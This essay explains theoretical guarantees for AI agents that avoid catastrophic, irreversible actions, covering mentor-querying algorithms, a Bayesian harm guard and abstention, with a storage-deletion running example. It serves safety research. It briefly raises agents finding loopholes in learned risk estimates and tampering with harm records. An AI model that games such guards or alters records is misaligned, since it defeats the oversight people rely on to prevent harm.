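The rules so far need an estimate of p, or records from which the owner can make one. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have neither. Learning algorithms usually handle this by trial and error. The agent tries each action, observes the results and gradually favours what worked. Proofs that this succeeds are usually about *regret*, the gap between the agent's total payoff and a reference policy's. They show that the average regret per decision shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

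Suppose there are fifty kinds of storage volumes, and the agent deletes one of each to find out which kinds people need. If ten kinds are in use, these experiments lose a net 9,500. That loss hardly matters if the agent then earns a million from another 100,000 correct deletions. But if one of the experiments bankrupts the company, the agent can't make up the loss with later deletions.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Some proofs assume a limit on the loss from any one action. Others assume that the agent is periodically returned to its starting state, or that it can get from any state to any other.

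Without such an assumption, the agent may have to choose between an untried action that leads to high rewards forever and another that leads to low rewards forever, with no way to tell them apart beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learner can guarantee a good result here. Some proofs avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, but they then count an agent in Hell as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

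### The chance of getting through the whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a mentor, who has a fixed policy and, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The payoff μᵢ of decision i is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that decision, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is then the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ,

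and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

One dangerous decision can lower the product of the payoffs much more than their average. If 999 decisions are perfectly safe and one is certain to fail, the average payoff is 0.999 but the product is zero. The product can also approach zero even when the average risk shrinks as runs get longer. If the risk per decision is 1/√n in a run of n decisions, it falls to 1% in a run of 10,000, but the agent has practically no chance of surviving all of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero. They also require the share of decisions in which the agent asks to approach zero, since otherwise it could ask every time. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

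This objective ignores the gains from acting. If archiving is always safe, the agent can reach a product of 1 by archiving everything, and it has nothing to learn. The problem is hard only where either choice could be fatal. For example, if a volume is exposed to attackers, deleting it may destroy data that somebody needs, and keeping it may let that data leak.

### Why asking less can make failure almost certain

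To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the risk by at most a constant K times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, they prove that for any algorithm that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of decisions, there are problems on which the expected regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. On these problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

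The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is slightly risky in the middle and safe at the edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one, and it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

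The proof uses more sections than questions, so that the agent can't ask about all of them, but fewer sections than decisions. With as many sections as decisions, each wrong guess would add so little risk that the agent might well survive. Suppose K = 1 and there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent gets no answer about at least 9,000 sections. It then guesses wrong in about 450,000 decisions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

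### When the agent can learn to stop asking

The negative result depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough in one of two senses.

One measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "delete a volume if nobody has opened it for more than x days" have a VC dimension of 1. Depending on x, such a rule can delete or keep any single volume, but no value of x deletes a volume idle for 10 days and keeps one idle for 100. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also *smooth*, meaning that no narrow group of them comes up too often.

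If an adversary may pick each situation exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. The idle-time rules fail this stricter test, because an adversary can keep choosing volumes in the middle of the remaining range for x. (Plaut and colleagues show that some classes like this are still learnable, but leave the general case open.)

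The algorithm works as follows for two actions:

1. It replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight.
2. In a random share of decisions, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently.
3. In the other decisions, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that policy would take.
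4. It searches the stored answers for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The random questions limit how often the agent chooses wrongly, and the similarity test limits how much risk each wrong choice adds. Suppose one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, describes each situation, and the run has a million decisions. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 wrong choices and each adds a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. It asks at random in about 100,000 decisions and needs at most about 10,000 more questions for unfamiliar situations. In a longer run, the agent can use a smaller distance in the similarity test, so both the total risk and the share of decisions in which it asks fall.

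With k features, the bound on regret is proportional to n^(−1/(2k+1)), and the number of questions to n^((4k+1)/(4k+2)), again without the other factors.

| Features | Bound on the added risk over a million decisions | Share of decisions in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, the upper bound on the added risk falls to 0.01 only after 10⁴² decisions. The algorithm may do better than these bounds, but including the omitted factors would make most of them worse.

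The result also depends on wrong choices being only slightly risky in familiar situations. Plaut and colleagues show that if any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, no algorithm can succeed in general, even with smooth situations and a finite VC dimension. The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too.

### Actions that change later situations

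In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same series of situations. But an agent that deletes the wrong database will face different problems the next day from a mentor who kept it. The 2025 extension therefore runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. The agent's actions can lead to states it can never leave, and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind relied on a finite number, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

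The proof first shows that an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to receive the right answer after every decision, still works if it receives answers only at random intervals. Adding the similarity test then makes the algorithm avoid catastrophes. Finally, the proof shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor, although it never observes a reward.

The last step works because the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this to bound how far the agent's states drift from those the mentor would have reached. If the total catastrophe regret is R, the agent's expected reward is at most (n + 1)R below the mentor's.

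The average shortfall per decision approaches zero because R does, though the total can still grow. With ten features and a million decisions, the average shortfall (for rewards between 0 and 1) and the share of questions are both still about 53%, again without the other factors. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm "is not ready for practical usage". It needs a perfect measure of similarity, full knowledge of the current state, and a list of policies that takes a lot of computation to build.

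### Blocking an action if any plausible theory makes it too dangerous

Safety may also be possible without a mentor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that estimates the danger of each proposed action from past observations. It illustrates the guard with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the correct member, whereas the highest estimate is always at least as high as the true probability.

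In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others. The guard starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guard blocks an action if any of the theories it keeps gives a probability of harm above a limit C.

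The main result is that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any point in the run.

The proof tracks the probability that the guard assigns to the true theory. Misleading evidence can lower this probability, but the inverse of the probability doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior, however long the run is. Unless it falls that far, the guard keeps the theory.

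The guarantee therefore depends on a prior that nobody can check. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. If the prior is one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the guard keeps many more theories, any of which can block an action. If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't hold. Bengio and colleagues have another version for observations that are independent and come from an unchanging source. It uses only one cautious theory and doesn't require choosing α, but it gives no bound on how much data is enough.

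In the earlier run, the storage agent's failure rate is either 0.1% or 1.9%, each with a prior of one half. For δ = 5%, α must be just below 0.025. With C = 1%, the guard at first keeps both rates and blocks every deletion. After 202 clean deletions, the probability of the higher rate falls below α, and the guard, unlike a maxmin rule with a fixed set of rates, drops that rate and allows deletions. If the higher rate is the true one, the chance of 202 clean deletions in a row is about 2%, within the 5% that the guarantee allows. But a guard that blocks every deletion produces no evidence about deletions, so the 202 must come from another source, such as the records of human administrators.

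Bengio and colleagues also consider harm that nobody records. A theory of when harm happens and a theory of when it is recorded make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guard is likely to keep both theories. If the correct one counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard could then block the first attempt to tamper.

### The exploding bandit

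Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten known features, each either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, which also includes random noise. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guard.

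| Probability of harm that the guard compares with C | Result |
|---|---|
| The true one, which a real guard couldn't know | almost no explosions at low limits, many at C = 0.1 |
| The average over all theories | no explosions at low limits, but frequent ones at higher limits, generally with less reward than when using the true probability |
| The highest among the kept theories, α near 0 | few explosions, but the guard blocks almost every action and the agent earns little |
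| The highest among the kept theories, middling α | similar to using the average |
| The highest among the kept theories, α near 1 | the guard rarely blocks anything, and explosions are frequent |

With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, which is so cautious that the guard blocks almost everything. At middling values of α, the guard loses most of its formal guarantee and does about as well as simple averaging. At large values, it usually underestimates the danger of actions with a 50% chance of exploding. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the highest estimate to the average if the owner also cares about reward.

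Even a guard that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### Comparing the two guarantees

| | Plaut and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must supply | a safe mentor, a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity | a list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior for each |
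| What the agent learns from | the mentor's answers | any observations that bear on the theories |
| Guarantee for the run | the chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the run gets longer | with probability 1 − δ, the guard never underestimates the danger of an action |
| Price of caution | questions, whose share falls slowly | blocked actions, with no limit on how many |

An owner can combine the Bayesian guarantee with a risk budget to limit the chance of failure over a whole run. The chance of any failure in n decisions is at most δ + nC, where δ bounds the chance that the guard ever underestimates a risk and C is the most risk it allows per decision. For a budget of 5% over 1,000 deletions, the owner could choose δ = 1% and C = 0.00004. This limit holds for a run of any fixed length, whereas the mentor guarantee is of little use for runs too short for its bound to be small.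 But the smaller δ requires a smaller α, so the guard blocks even more actions.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. An agent could also ask the mentor whenever the guard blocks an action. The answers would provide evidence that would be unsafe for the agent to collect itself, though a real mentor makes mistakes and has limited time.

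### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option, abstaining, which always gives a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes only gradually between similar situations. The agent knows one kind of situation in which acting is worthwhile, and measures how far each new situation is from it.

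An agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if situations very far from the familiar one are common enough. In some cases the agent should always abstain, even though it may miss every gain. Suppose each situation's distance from the familiar one equals the number of rounds in the run. Acting might earn 1 each time, or it might lose an amount proportional to the distance. A single test could therefore lose about as much as the whole run could gain.

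Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and abstains outside it. It divides the situations inside the boundary into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there is harmful. The boundary moves outward with the logarithm of the run's length, because larger mistakes are tolerable in a longer run. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero, though very slowly if there are many features.

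This approach suits an owner who can bear some losses of 990, but not one whom a single wrong deletion would ruin. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any error. The agent must also see the result of each action immediately, which is often impossible with storage volumes.

### Training a predictor of harm

The Bayesian guard needs a probability for every theory, which nobody can compute exactly for the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates these probabilities and favours simpler theories that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further and proposes training a neural network to approximate the Bayesian answer to a question such as "will this action cause harm?" A guard then withholds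 the output if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

Their main theorem concerns a different danger from the earlier bound, namely that training produces a predictor whose errors consistently hide some serious harm. The probability of this is at most

R × E,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors that fit the training target equally well, and E is the most that training can multiply that share. With made-up values of one in a million for R and 100 for E, the bound is 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. They argue that E is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

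This argument doesn't apply to a single wrong deletion, because one honest mistake can cause it. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the ideal Bayesian answer would recognise the relevant dangers. The theorem doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

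### Distance from language-model agents

The evidence for all these methods comes from proofs, simulations and small artificial problems. To use a mentor as Plaut and colleagues propose, a language-model agent would need a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. A developer could compare numerical representations of the agent's commands and their context, but those may leave out a detail that matters. For example, a similarity test based mainly on names would have confused PocketOS's production volume with the staging volume of the same name. An agent can already follow the simpler rule of asking for help whenever no approved case resembles the current one, but that rule doesn't provide the guarantee.

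The Bayesian guard is further from use in its full form because nobody can list every theory about a company's computer systems. The 2026 predictor is meant to avoid such a list, but part of its design is still a set of requirements rather than a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that an agent might learn to find loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

An owner can still apply the idea to a short list of specific worries, such as "this team keeps live data in volumes named 'test'" or "this token can delete production volumes". The agent would estimate the chance of harm if each one were true, then wait until a check or the records had ruled out those that make the action too dangerous. This protects only against the dangers on the list.
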